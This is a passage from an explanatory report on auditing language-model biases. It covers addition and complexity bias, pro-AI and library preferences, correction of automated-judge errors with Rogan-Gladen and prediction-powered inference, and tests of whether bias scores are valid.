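| Longer summary after editing | 1.6% | 40.8% | – |

The results depend heavily on the task. Claude always added a brick but almost never added an ingredient. Even changing the letters in a puzzle from "abb" to "abab" reduced the larger Llama model's share of additions from 98 to 67 percent.

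The smaller Llama model showed the opposite preference on the Lego towers, removing a brick in 98.1 percent of valid answers. This may be because it followed the prompt more literally than the other models did. The prompt asked for equal towers "using the fewest number of pieces", and removing a brick leaves eight pieces while adding one leaves ten.

The palindrome and Lego results also don't show excess complexity, because adding and removing each take one step. The sandwich task comes closer to showing it, since removing the banana solves the problem and any new ingredient is unnecessary.

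A better test varies whether removal is the more efficient option. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a grid task and a summary-editing task, comparing 1,339 human participants with 1,760 outputs from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Both models added more often than people did. When removal was more efficient, people added less, but GPT-4 added more. GPT-4o also added less in the summary task, but efficiency had no effect on its outputs in the grid task. In the summary task, both models added more when the instruction used a positive verb instead of a neutral one, so asking a model to "improve" a text may make the result longer.

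One possible cause is the language that models learn from. Uhler and colleagues cite evidence that English uses words for increases more often than words for decreases, and that GPT-3 was more likely to predict "adding" than "removing" after verbs of change.

None of these tests included a model released in 2025 or 2026. They show that earlier models had an addition bias on some tasks, but current models would have to be tested separately.

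### Counting complexity in code

Code is a useful case because a program can count its parts and run tests to check that it works. Lines of code measure size. Cyclomatic complexity measures branching, and for a single function it is the number of decision points, such as "if" and "while", plus one. Halstead volume combines length and vocabulary:

V = N × log₂ n,

where N is the total number of operators and operands in the code and n is the number of different ones. The maintainability index combines all three:

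MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 CC − 16.2 ln S,

where CC is cyclomatic complexity and S is the number of lines. A higher score is supposed to mean easier upkeep. However, doubling the number of lines lowers the score by about 11 points even if V and CC stay the same, which is as much as adding 49 decision points. The index is therefore largely another measure of size, and does not record what anyone spent on maintenance.

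Three studies that used these measures seem to disagree. *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with people who had entered programming contests before 2020. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Ashrafi, 2026) compared six ways of organising the same model into a team of agents. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay, 2026) had 20 programmers solve tasks with and without an AI assistant.

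| | Xu and colleagues | Ashrafi | Saghi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 contest problems | 164 short Python functions | Algorithm and design tasks in Python |
| Comparison | Models and human contestants | Heavier and leaner agent designs | Assisted and unassisted programmers |
| Lines of code | – | 53–60% more in heavier designs | 75.2 assisted, 45.6 unassisted |
| Branching | Lower than human in C/C++ for 10 of 11 models, higher in Python for all 11 | 33–44% more in heavier designs | 15.1 assisted, 6.6 unassisted |

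The choice of comparison group explains much of the conflict. Xu and colleagues used human contest code as the baseline, and the same models' code looked simpler than the human code in C++ but more complex in Python. Contestants who write Python may favour compact code, or they may differ in other ways from those who write C++. The result also depends on the metric. The models' Python had more branches than the human Python, but the human Python had the second-lowest maintainability score of the 12 groups.

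In the study by Saghi and colleagues, the assisted programmers also finished more of the work. Two raters judged 32 of the 40 assisted solutions fully correct, compared with 18 of the 40 unassisted ones. Only 19 of the unassisted solutions ran without errors, and seven were just outlines or descriptions. A finished program is usually longer than an unfinished one, so an unknown part of the 30-line difference comes from completeness rather than excess code. Comparing only correct, working solutions to the same task would help separate the two.

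Ashrafi compared six designs for generating code with a language model. In the simplest, one call to the model writes the code. The others add an analyst that plans the work, a tester that reviews the code without running it, or a debugger that runs it and repairs failures. Three designs produced lean code. The other three produced code with roughly 50 to 130 percent more lines and Halstead volume, and a smaller increase in branching. All six passed between 84 and 92 percent of the tasks, and the two with the highest pass rates produced lean code. The gap remained on the tasks that all six designs solved.

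One task was to return the largest number in a list. The lean designs used two lines that called Python's built-in function for this. The heavier ones used ten lines that checked the type of the input, handled an empty list and looped through the numbers. Both versions passed the tests, but this shows only that they perform equally well on what the tests cover. The ten-line version is longer than necessary if the list always contains numbers, but the extra checks could be useful in a program that sometimes receives an empty list.

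Ashrafi suggests that the gap arises because the debugger simplifies the analyst's overbuilt code, but this explanation is less convincing than the gap itself. The debugger runs only after code fails the visible tests, and most code from the design without a debugger passed. In the list example, the analyst's design produced ten working lines, which a debugger should have left unchanged, yet the combined design produced two. The designs may differ in some other way, such as the coder's prompt. Ashrafi also used only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and generated each program once, so the result doesn't establish that newer agent teams write heavier code.

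### Default solutions

A model can also favour a familiar tool or a fashionable idea regardless of the task. This preference may add unnecessary parts to a solution, but it is distinct from a preference for complexity.

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks without naming a library (a package of ready-made code) to use. The models used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. In up to 45 percent of the tasks where a model imported NumPy, the reference solution did not use it. Each unnecessary library is one more part to install and update. The prompt told the models to use an external library, which could inflate these figures, although the researchers found similar preferences with other prompts. A reference solution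 is also only one good answer, so using NumPy where it doesn't appear isn't always a mistake.

The researchers then asked the models for initial code for five projects that needed high speed or close control of memory, for which Python is a poor fit. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust. When asked directly which language was best, the models named the one they used most in only 7 of the 40 cases. This is another gap between stated and revealed preference, but it isn't a preference for complexity, because Python code is often shorter and easier to write than the alternatives.

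AI itself may be the fashionable option for a business. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for five ranked recommendations on investments, studies, careers and start-ups. The prompts did not mention AI, but an AI option appeared in 75 percent of the lists, with an average rank of 1.2 in those lists. The researchers call this prominence rather than bias because nobody knows how often AI should appear, and it might, for example, be the best field to study.

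They therefore looked for a bias where records could supply a baseline. They matched 495 pairs of American jobs, one related to AI and one not, by occupation, state, industry and other details. The AI jobs paid 2.7 percent more. When the researchers kept a job's details fixed and swapped only its title for the AI one, the models' salary estimates rose by 10.2 percent. The excess is

1.102 / 1.027 − 1 ≈ 7 percent.

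This label swap has an outside standard, so it is strong evidence that these models overvalue an AI label on a job, but it doesn't show that they recommend AI tools to firms that would do better without them. An auditor could test that with cases where a firm has already solved the problem without AI.

### Isolating jargon with a double rewrite

Hard language needs its own test. An answer full of technical terms may also be longer or better informed, so a judge that prefers it may be responding to those qualities rather than the language.

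Bharadwaj and colleagues separated jargon from these features by rewriting each answer twice. A language model first rewrote an ordinary answer with more jargon, then rewrote that version to remove the jargon. The researchers compared the two rewrites, rather than the jargon version and the original, so that any polish or errors added by rewriting would be in both texts.

In one example, the plain answer is that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight. In the jargon version, physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and promotes "adipocyte lipolysis".

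The researchers made such pairs for 100 questions and had three people judge each pair. They calculated two rates:

Skew = (1/N) × Σ Mᵢ

Miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ |Mᵢ − Hᵢ|.

Here N is the number of pairs. Mᵢ is 1 if the model prefers the jargon version of pair i and 0 otherwise, and Hᵢ is the same for the majority of human judges. Skew is how often the model prefers jargon. Its baseline is the human skew, since people sometimes prefer jargon too. Miscalibration is how often the model and the human majority disagree.

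The two rates can differ a great deal. Suppose people prefer the jargon version in 30 of 100 pairs and a model prefers it in 60. The model's skew is 30 points too high. The model and the people disagree on 30 pairs if the model's 60 choices include all 30 of the people's, and on 90 pairs if there is no overlap. An auditor who reports only skew would miss this difference.

The 39 percent disagreement reported earlier is an average, and the rate varied widely between features. Across four reward models, it was about 15 percent for list formatting but more than 50 percent for jargon and for vagueness. A coin toss would disagree with people half the time on average, so for jargon these reward models predicted people's choices worse than chance. Retraining on altered examples reduced that disagreement. Models used as automated judges differed most from people on length and vagueness.

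Some of the disagreement may come from pairs where people saw little difference. The human judges could call a tie, and the formula counts a tie as not preferring jargon, so a model that picked the jargon version would be marked wrong. The baseline also reflects the taste of general readers. A doctor might reasonably prefer the technical version, so an auditor should recruit judges from the people who will read the answers.

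### A test for advice outside code

Management advice has no test suite, so an auditor has to build one from cases with a verified simple solution. A case might describe a firm of thirty people that lost nine in a year, eight of whom named the shift-swap rule as their reason for leaving. A sister branch dropped the same rule, kept every shift covered and then had fewer departures. Before giving the case to any model, the auditor should have several experienced managers independently confirm that dropping the rule would meet the owner's need.

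The set also needs cases where the right answer is to add something, such as a firm that has no way to report an unsafe machine. Without them, a model that always recommended removal would get a perfect score.

Raters then score each answer twice. For adequacy, they check it against the needs in the case, such as fewer departures and full shifts. For complexity, they count the actions the owner would have to take and record the hours and fees needed each month afterwards. A list of five alternatives counts as one action if the owner is meant to pick one, and a five-part programme counts as five. The auditor can report word count and jargon separately, and give the adequacy raters a plain list of the recommended actions so that style doesn't affect their scores.

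The excess for an adequate answer is

excess = actions recommended − actions in the verified simple solution.

The invented results below come from 100 cases that one action would solve.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate answers | 90 | 60 |
| Average actions, all adequate answers | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Average actions, 55 cases both solved | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Model B gives simpler advice but fails four times as often. A single score that combined adequacy and simplicity could rank either model first, depending on the weights. The 55 shared cases give the fairest comparison of complexity, because Model A also gave adequate answers on harder cases that Model B failed. On the shared cases, Model A recommends two unnecessary actions on average.

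The auditor can then repeat the cases with one added sentence: "Consider removing something as well as adding something." If Model A now recommends dropping the rule, it had probably overlooked that option, and users could get simpler advice by adding the sentence themselves. If it still recommends new schemes, a reminder isn't enough to change its advice. Giving the original cases to human advisers would show whether the model recommends additions more often than the people it might replace.

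## Correcting for the errors of automated judges

IssueBench collects 636,000 responses from each model. A person who labelled one response a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than five working years to label them all. Audits of this size therefore depend on automated judges, and a judge's errors don't average out over many responses if they mostly go in the same direction.

Asking the same judge several times doesn't remove its mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) had seven open-weight models judge each item ten times. On their main test set, the ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a judge that misreads an answer usually misreads it again.

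### How a judge distorts a rate

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model assumes an American workplace when the question names no country. The judge's sensitivity is the share it labels "American" among answers that make this assumption. Its specificity is the share it labels "not American" among the other answers. The auditor estimates both by having people label a sample of the same answers.

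The true rate, T, is the share of answers that really make the assumption. The raw rate, R, is the share that the judge labels "American", which includes some answers it has mislabelled:

R = T × sensitivity + (1 − T) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for T gives the correction:

T = (R + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to automated judges.

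Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. For a model with a true rate of 20 percent, the raw rate is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

For a model with a true rate of 40 percent, it is 54 percent. Both rates are too high, and the 20-point difference between the models has shrunk to 12. The correction recovers the first model's true rate:

(0.42 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.6 = 0.2.

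The denominator, 0.6, is called Youden's J. It is the fraction of a true difference that remains in the raw rates, and it equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

The error also depends on the true rate. This judge would report 30 percent for a model that never assumed an American workplace, but it would understate any true rate above 75 percent. An auditor therefore can't correct the raw rates by subtracting the same number of points from each.

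Overall accuracy is a poor guide to these errors. When the true rate is 20 percent, this judge is 74 percent accurate, but a judge that labelled every answer "not American" would be 80 percent accurate despite missing every American one.

The same correction works with more than two labels, but the auditor must then estimate how often the judge confuses each label with every other. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided extreme ratings on a six-point scale. The judge put 312 of 1,000 items in a category that actually had 250, and the correction reduced that count to 265. The auditor needs enough human-labelled examples of every category, and these are hard to collect when some categories are rare.

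### When the judge's errors differ between groups

A judge can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose models A and B both have a true rate of 20 percent. Model A uses American spelling, which the judge sometimes mistakes for an American assumption, and model B uses British spelling. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.7 for A and 0.9 for B. The raw rates are

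A: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

B: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

The judge has produced the whole 16-point gap. The formula removes it if the auditor has human labels for each model's answers. If the auditor measures the judge only on model A and uses those figures for both, the estimate for B is

(0.26 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = −0.07.

The gap has grown from 16 points to 27 because using the same figures for both models divides the raw gap by J. The auditor can at least tell from the negative rate that something is wrong. If both true rates were 50 percent, the same mistake would give estimates of 50 and 33 percent, which look plausible.

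Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. Two judges graded biology answers from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12 to 13 points behind. After a correction that used one set of human labels for both models, it appeared 22 to 33 points behind. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma, with J values of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen.

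Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. But an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that one set of labels is enough. On mathematics questions, the intervals included zero, yet the shared correction turned a near tie into an apparent gap of 6 to 9 points.

An automated judge's errors can also distort comparisons between languages, countries or types of source. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that a model may label some language styles or demographic groups less accurately than others, and that labelling errors can mislead even when overall accuracy is high. Auditors should therefore collect human labels for every group they compare.

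### Prediction-powered inference

A second correction doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. In prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, people label a random sample of the answers. The auditor then subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its rate on the full set:

estimate = judge's rate on full set − (judge's rate on sample − human rate on sample).

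For example, a judge labels 42 percent of 20,000 answers "American". In a random sample of 200 of those answers, the judge gives that label to 86 (43 percent) and people give it to 42 (21 percent). The judge's rate is 22 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 20,000 is 42 − 22 = 20 percent. The method also works for numerical scores, such as ratings of tone.

The first correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the labelled sample as in the full set. Prediction-powered inference instead assumes that the two sets have the same average error, which changes with the true rate.

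The difference matters if the auditor deliberately builds a sample in which half the answers are American. The example judge would label 60 percent of them "American", an average error of 10 points. Subtracting those 10 points from the judge's original 42 percent gives 32 percent, 12 points too high. The first correction would still give the correct 20 percent. Lee and colleagues confirmed this advantage in simulations.

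Neither correction is safe if the judge behaves differently on the new answers, for instance because they are longer. Changing the judge's prompt can also change its errors. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the examples in a judge's prompt while keeping the answers fixed. Using more "yes" than "no" examples raised measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark, but using more "no" examples did not lower it. Auditors should balance the examples, keep the prompt fixed and draw the labelled sample at random from the answers they are auditing.

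With a random sample, both corrections are valid and the choice depends on precision. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the first correction in large samples unless the judge is perfect. A tuned version does better still:

estimate = human rate on sample + λ × (judge's rate on full set − judge's rate on sample).

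The auditor chooses λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible. Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary method, and at 0 the estimate doesn't use the judge at all.

The table shows 95 percent margins of error in percentage points. They come from Chen and colleagues' formulas, applied to a true rate of 20 percent, 200 random human labels and a very large full set.

| Method | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 | Both 0.95 |
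|---|---|---|
| First correction | ±10.0 | ±3.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.4 | ±3.1 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±4.8 | ±2.9 |
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 | ±5.5 |

With the weaker judge, two of the three corrections give less precise estimates than the human labels alone. The tuned version improves precision only as much as about 60 more human labels would, compared with about 550 more when it uses the better judge.

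### How the human sample limits certainty

Only a better judge or more human labels would reduce the margins in the table, and halving them with the same judge would take four times as many human labels. Having the judge label more answers would not help, because the calculation already assumes a very large full set.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They used 10 percent of the votes as human labels, about 41 to 49 for each pair of models. The 90 percent confidence intervals for a model's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with the first correction and 27 to 30 points wide with tuned prediction-powered inference. By a standard calculation, the same human labels alone would give an interval about 25 points wide, so adding these judges did not make the estimates more precise.

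Lee and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena data and found that the first correction was no more precise than human labels alone with any of seven judges. On an easier benchmark, it was more precise even with a smaller judge, so auditors have to check whether the correction helps on their own task.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a software tool that requires at least 15 human labels before it reports a corrected result. Fifteen is far too few for most audits, because at a true rate of 20 percent, 15 human labels alone give a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points.

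Comparing two models takes more labels than estimating the rate for one. With 200 labels for each of models A and B, the tuned method would estimate the difference between them to within about 6 points. That is enough to show that the 16-point gap is false, but not to detect a true gap of 4 points.

### When human raters disagree

Both corrections treat the human labels as the truth, but those labels can be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge's measured sensitivity and specificity then describe its agreement with the raters, not with the truth. If a rater mislabels an answer because they don't know that a 401(k) is American, a clearer guide or a second rater can correct the label.

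An owner and an employee may both read an answer carefully and disagree about whether it treats the staff's side fairly, without either being mistaken. Suppose owners call 10 percent of the answers unfair and employees call 40 percent unfair. The average would be 25 percent for a panel with equal numbers of each, and 16 percent for one with four owners for every employee. Neither average matches either group's view, so the auditor should report each group's rate and correct the judge separately for each group.

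*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) tested this approach on ratings of how offensive online comments were, comparing estimates of each age group's average rating with that group's own ratings. For raters aged 50 and over, GPT-5.2 alone was off by 24 to 28 percentage points. Telling it to answer as someone from the group didn't help. Prediction-powered inference with about 22 labels from the group reduced the error to 5.6 points.

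Mehrotra and colleagues also tried assigning more labels to groups for which the model seemed least accurate. This reduced the error for the oldest group only slightly, to 5.2 points, while the average error across age groups rose from 3.9 to 6.0. Recruiting enough raters from every group is simpler. Their study used demographic groups, but they suggest the method could also work for professions.

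A judge that matches raters overall may still match one group poorly. *AltRA-Test* (2026) provides a test of whether a judge can stand in for human raters. Four judges passed when all the raters were pooled, but only one passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The failures were narrow, and two of the judges failed only in the Latinx group.

People outside a group don't reliably predict its members' judgments. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), people made larger errors predicting the judgments of another gender than those of their own, especially when women predicted men's. A language model's error varied less across groups, so a model may be a reasonable fallback when an auditor can't recruit members. But an auditor who wants to know how shift managers see an answer should ask them whenever possible.

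### When the judge shares the bias

A judge that assumes workplaces are American may miss the same assumption in an answer. Suppose 60 percent of answers make this assumption, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.95. Its raw rate would be 26 percent. Comparing its labels with those of raters who recognise every American assumption would reveal the low sensitivity, and the first correction would then recover the 60 percent.

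If the raters are Americans who miss half of these assumptions themselves, they will report a rate of 30 percent. The judge's 26 percent will then look nearly right, and neither correction can recover the missing cases. The auditor needs raters from the countries where the advice would be wrong.

*JuICE* (2026) provides evidence of such blind spots. Native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice. One story set in Bangladesh put a character in a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. None of the ten main judges found more than 48 percent of the errors the native speakers marked. The six best judges were weakest at noticing missing cultural context, finding 19 to 31 percent of those errors. The human raters came mainly from universities, so they may also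 have missed errors that other residents would notice.

Better instructions helped only a little. With definitions and examples of each type of error, one judge found 39 percent of the errors instead of 34, but the share of its reports that were correct fell from 60 to 52 percent.

A second judge from another developer can reveal errors specific to the first. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), human raters disagreed more often on answers where two judges disagreed, so these answers are good candidates for extra human review. But agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right. The six best judges in *JuICE* came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all had trouble with missing context, so people should also check a random sample of the answers on which the judges agree.

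A judge may also share the audited model's source preference. When the judge rates how well an answer supports its advice, the auditor should hide the names of journals and magazines, though this won't remove a bias towards jargon. A judge that classifies the sources needs to see the names, so the auditor should make that a separate task. The auditor can also run a label swap on the judge.

Auditors can't list in advance every bias a judge might have. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for unknown ones. One model rewrites the worse of two answers to appeal to a judge with a suspected bias, such as a preference for novel information. If the judge then makes more errors, the method records the bias. It found 14 to 48 biases in each of seven small models, and the rewrites raised the models' error rates by 6.9 points on average. This figure is probably too high, because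 *BIASSCOPE* measured the increase on the same test set it had used to select the biases. The method can still suggest which biases to check for, and labelling a fresh random sample will show how much they affect the audit.

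## Checking that a score measures the intended bias

Even after an auditor corrects for the judge's errors, a score may measure something other than the intended bias. Suppose a model scores 20 points for favouring academic sources every week for a month. The model may be picking the longest search results, and the journal abstracts in the audit may be longer than the managers' accounts. If so, repeating the audit would give 20 points again, because the abstracts would still be longer.

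The steady result shows that the score is reliable, but it doesn't establish construct validity, which is how well the score measures a preference for academic sources.

The tests below apply to one score, based on matched comparisons of academic and practitioner search results. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which an agent picks only the academic result, minus the percentage in which it picks only the practitioner result. An agent with no preference scores 0.

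### Repeating and rewording the test

The simplest check of reliability is to run the whole audit twice and compare the scores. Counting how often individual choices match is less informative, because a lopsided agent matches itself by chance. If an agent picked the academic result at random 90 percent of the time, two runs would agree on

0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent

of the choices. The auditor should report this chance figure next to the observed agreement.

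Rewording a request without changing its meaning should leave the score roughly the same. Changing the topic or language may change the score, because the agent may really favour journals more in requests about pay than in requests about shift rules, or more in English than in Portuguese. The auditor should report scores for each topic and language separately instead of treating every difference as noise. Native speakers should check that translated requests mean the same thing before the auditor compares languages.

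In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) measured how much a score depends on how the question is asked. They put the same 200 English statements of social stereotypes to eight models using 401 prompt templates, which produced 641,600 responses. The templates varied the task, the tone, the role assigned to the model and the person or group credited with the view.

A separate test used five wordings of the same question, such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" The answer changed at least once for 17.1 percent of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement. Some of these changes were random. On a smaller set, using three wordings changed 10.5 percent of answers on average, while asking the identical question three times changed 6.3 percent. The gap of about 4 points may not hold for other models, because its confidence interval includes zero when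 the calculation accounts for variation between models as well as between statements.

The rewordings moved each model's overall score by 5 to 14 points but mostly left the models in the same order. Changing the task affected the order more. Gan and colleagues turned the same statements into four kinds of task, and 9 of the 28 pairs of models changed order at least once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked about 15 points less biased than Llama 3 70B when the models answered questions about a short scene, but 14 points more biased when they chose the more natural of two sentences. An auditor who used only one of these two tasks could have recommended either model, depending on the task.

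### Why many conditions can be worth more than many samples

A condition is one way of asking, such as a particular task or tone. If an auditor uses K conditions and collects m responses in each, the standard error of the average score is roughly

√(σ_c² / K + σ_r² / (K × m)).

Here σ_c is the standard deviation between conditions, and σ_r is the standard deviation between responses within a condition. Collecting more responses in the same condition reduces only the error from σ_r. In the invented figures below, σ_c is 8 points and σ_r is 50 points, a typical value for yes/no answers that split about evenly.

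| Conditions | Responses in each | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 8.7 points |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8.1 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 4.0 points |

Ten times as many responses in one condition hardly help, while spreading the original 200 over 20 conditions halves the error.

Gan and colleagues found the same pattern. They repeatedly drew about 200 responses per model and compared the scores with the average over all 18 conditions that had a usable multiple-choice or yes/no answer.

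| Conditions covered | Average error | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 points | 20.6% |
| 4 | 6.3 points | 12.1% |
| 9 | 3.8 points | 8.1% |
| 18 | 1.9 points | 5.7% |

Drawing 200 responses at random from the whole collection worked about as well as deliberately covering every condition, so an auditor doesn't need an elaborate sampling plan. Random sampling gave an average error of 1.9 points and put 4.8 percent of pairs in the wrong order.

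The table partly reflects the researchers' decision to define the right answer as the average of all 18 conditions. A sample that covers all 18 is bound to come close to that average, and the study doesn't test whether it would predict the result in a nineteenth. An auditor who cares about only one setting, such as a product with a fixed prompt, should test only that setting.

### Reviewing the definition and the scoring rule

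Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about validity: face, content, convergent, discriminant, hypothesis, predictive and consequential. Face validity is whether the definition, the instrument and the results look reasonable. The auditor can test it by showing managers and researchers the source categories and some scored examples. A manager might notice that the guide classifies a consultant who has never run a firm as a practitioner. This check is quick but subjective, so it needs support from the other kinds of evidence.

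To assess content validity, reviewers check whether people dispute the concept, whether the definition covers its important parts and nothing else, and whether the scoring rule combines those parts sensibly. For the academic score, five managers and five researchers could separately list the types of source that matter and then classify the same 100 sources. If the two groups disagree about consultants' reports, the auditor can calculate the score using each group's classification.

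The scoring rule needs its own review because it can greatly change the result. For example, in 100 comparisons, an agent might pick only the academic result 6 times, only the practitioner result twice, and both or neither 92 times. Its score is 6 − 2 = 4 points. If the auditor dropped the 92 ties, the score would be 75 − 25 = 50 points, and an agent that rarely distinguishes between the sources would look strongly biased.

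Removing ties by forcing a choice can cause a similar problem. Gan and colleagues asked for both a choice and an explanation, and used three automated judges to label the explanations. In 31 percent of 7,959 responses, the model chose the stereotyped option but its explanation didn't endorse the stereotype. The opposite happened in 3 percent. An agent that must choose one source may likewise pick the journal but say that either source would be suitable.

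### Comparing the score with other measures

A score has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same or a similar concept. An auditor could run label swaps on the same models and calculate how much more academic the models' citations are than the pages they retrieved. The models should rank in a similar order on the original score and both of these measures.

This test needs many models. With eight, a rank correlation of 0.6 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.9, so the true correlation could be zero or very strong. With 50, the interval is roughly 0.4 to 0.75. Models from one developer tend to behave alike, so 50 models from three developers provide less evidence than 50 independent models would.

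Two measures can also agree because they share a method. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the rankings of 53 models on dozens of benchmarks. Race and gender scores from the same bias benchmark agreed more closely than gender scores from different benchmarks. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, using an automated judge predicted similar rankings far better than covering the same subject did. An auditor whose score relies on a judge should therefore compare it with a measure that doesn't, such as a test that swaps web addresses and uses a program to count the model's choices.

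Discriminant validity is the absence of close agreement with measures of different concepts. The academic score shouldn't mainly track the length of texts or the quality of their evidence. Desai and colleagues offer a relabelling statistic that an auditor can reuse:

R = average |ρ| with measures of the rival concept − average |ρ| with other measures of the intended concept.

Here ρ is the rank correlation between two measures across models, and the bars denote absolute value. A positive R suggests that the score fits the rival concept better.

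They applied it to accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social stereotypes. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may reason badly. BBQ accuracy had an R of 0.15 in favour of reasoning over bias, with a 95 percent interval of 0.07 to 0.23. This is a serious problem because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

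In a hypothetical audit, the score for academic preference has an average correlation of 0.45 with other measures of academic preference and 0.70 with measures of preference for long texts. The correlation with length preference is 0.25 higher, so the score probably reflects length more than source. The auditor should also check whether general ability affects the correlations, since more capable models may score higher on many unrelated measures.

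An experiment gives clearer evidence than these correlations. The auditor can lengthen the practitioner extracts with neutral sentences until they match the academic ones, then run the test again. If the score falls from 20 points to 3, most of the original score came from the difference in length. To control for evidence quality, the auditor can have reviewers grade each text without seeing the source names, then recalculate the score using only pairs with equal grades.

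### Do short tests predict realistic behaviour?

A score has predictive validity if it predicts something outside the measurement. The academic score should predict which sources a model uses in tasks that were not used to build the score, such as writing a full answer to a business owner's question.

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared short "trick tests" of gender and occupation with three writing tasks, using the same three measures of bias for both. In one trick test, the model had to identify whether "he" referred to the physician or the secretary in a sentence. The writing tasks were to write bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users and exercises for English learners.

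Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one looked least biased on all three measures in the short tests. In the writing tasks, it was least biased in only two of the nine combinations of task and measure, fewer than the three expected by chance. Three models are far too few to prove that the short tests had no value, although four Flan-PaLM models showed a similar pattern. The writing tasks also gave conflicting results, so one realistic task cannot safely replace the others.

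Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025), in *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, ran a stronger test by deliberately changing the models' behaviour. They trained three speech models to pick stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or neutral answers to multiple-choice questions. One model, Qwen2-Audio, learned to pick the anti-stereotyped answer in at least 99 percent of new questions from the same test. When they trained it on a different multiple-choice test instead, its share of anti-stereotyped answers on the first test rose from 50 to 59 percent for male voices but fell from 43 to 41 percent for female voices.

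The training carried over even less predictably to career advice, therapy, promotion decisions and stories. Some answers moved in the intended direction, while others didn't change or moved the other way. The study used only 20 voices per task, so it could have missed small effects. Still, it shows that a model can behave almost perfectly on a bias test and unreliably elsewhere.

A test can predict a behaviour better if it asks about that behaviour directly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that broad personality questionnaires predicted specific task behaviour poorly, while questions about the behaviour itself predicted it substantially better under the right conditions. But models that stated strong intentions to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers on an implicit test, another case where stated and revealed preferences differ. A test that uses management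 questions is therefore likely to be more useful than one about trust in science generally, provided it records what the model chooses.

The way people reach the model can matter too. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through the programming interface and the chat page. Repeated runs matched in correctness 96.9 percent of the time through the programming interface and 94.8 percent through the chat page, but the rank correlation between the two routes was only 0.52 on average.

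On BBQ, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 against 91.5 percent) but lower on the chat page (90.8 against 93.9 percent). Rankings changed most where scores were close, so the low correlation partly reflects near ties. The researchers also couldn't confirm that the API and the chat page used the same version of each model. An auditor who wants to describe a commercial product should test that product or check a sample of the API results in it.

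No published study has tested whether a model's score for preferring academic sources predicts which sources it uses in realistic advice. The evidence on other biases comes mostly from older or smaller models, but it gives no reason to assume that a short test will predict well.

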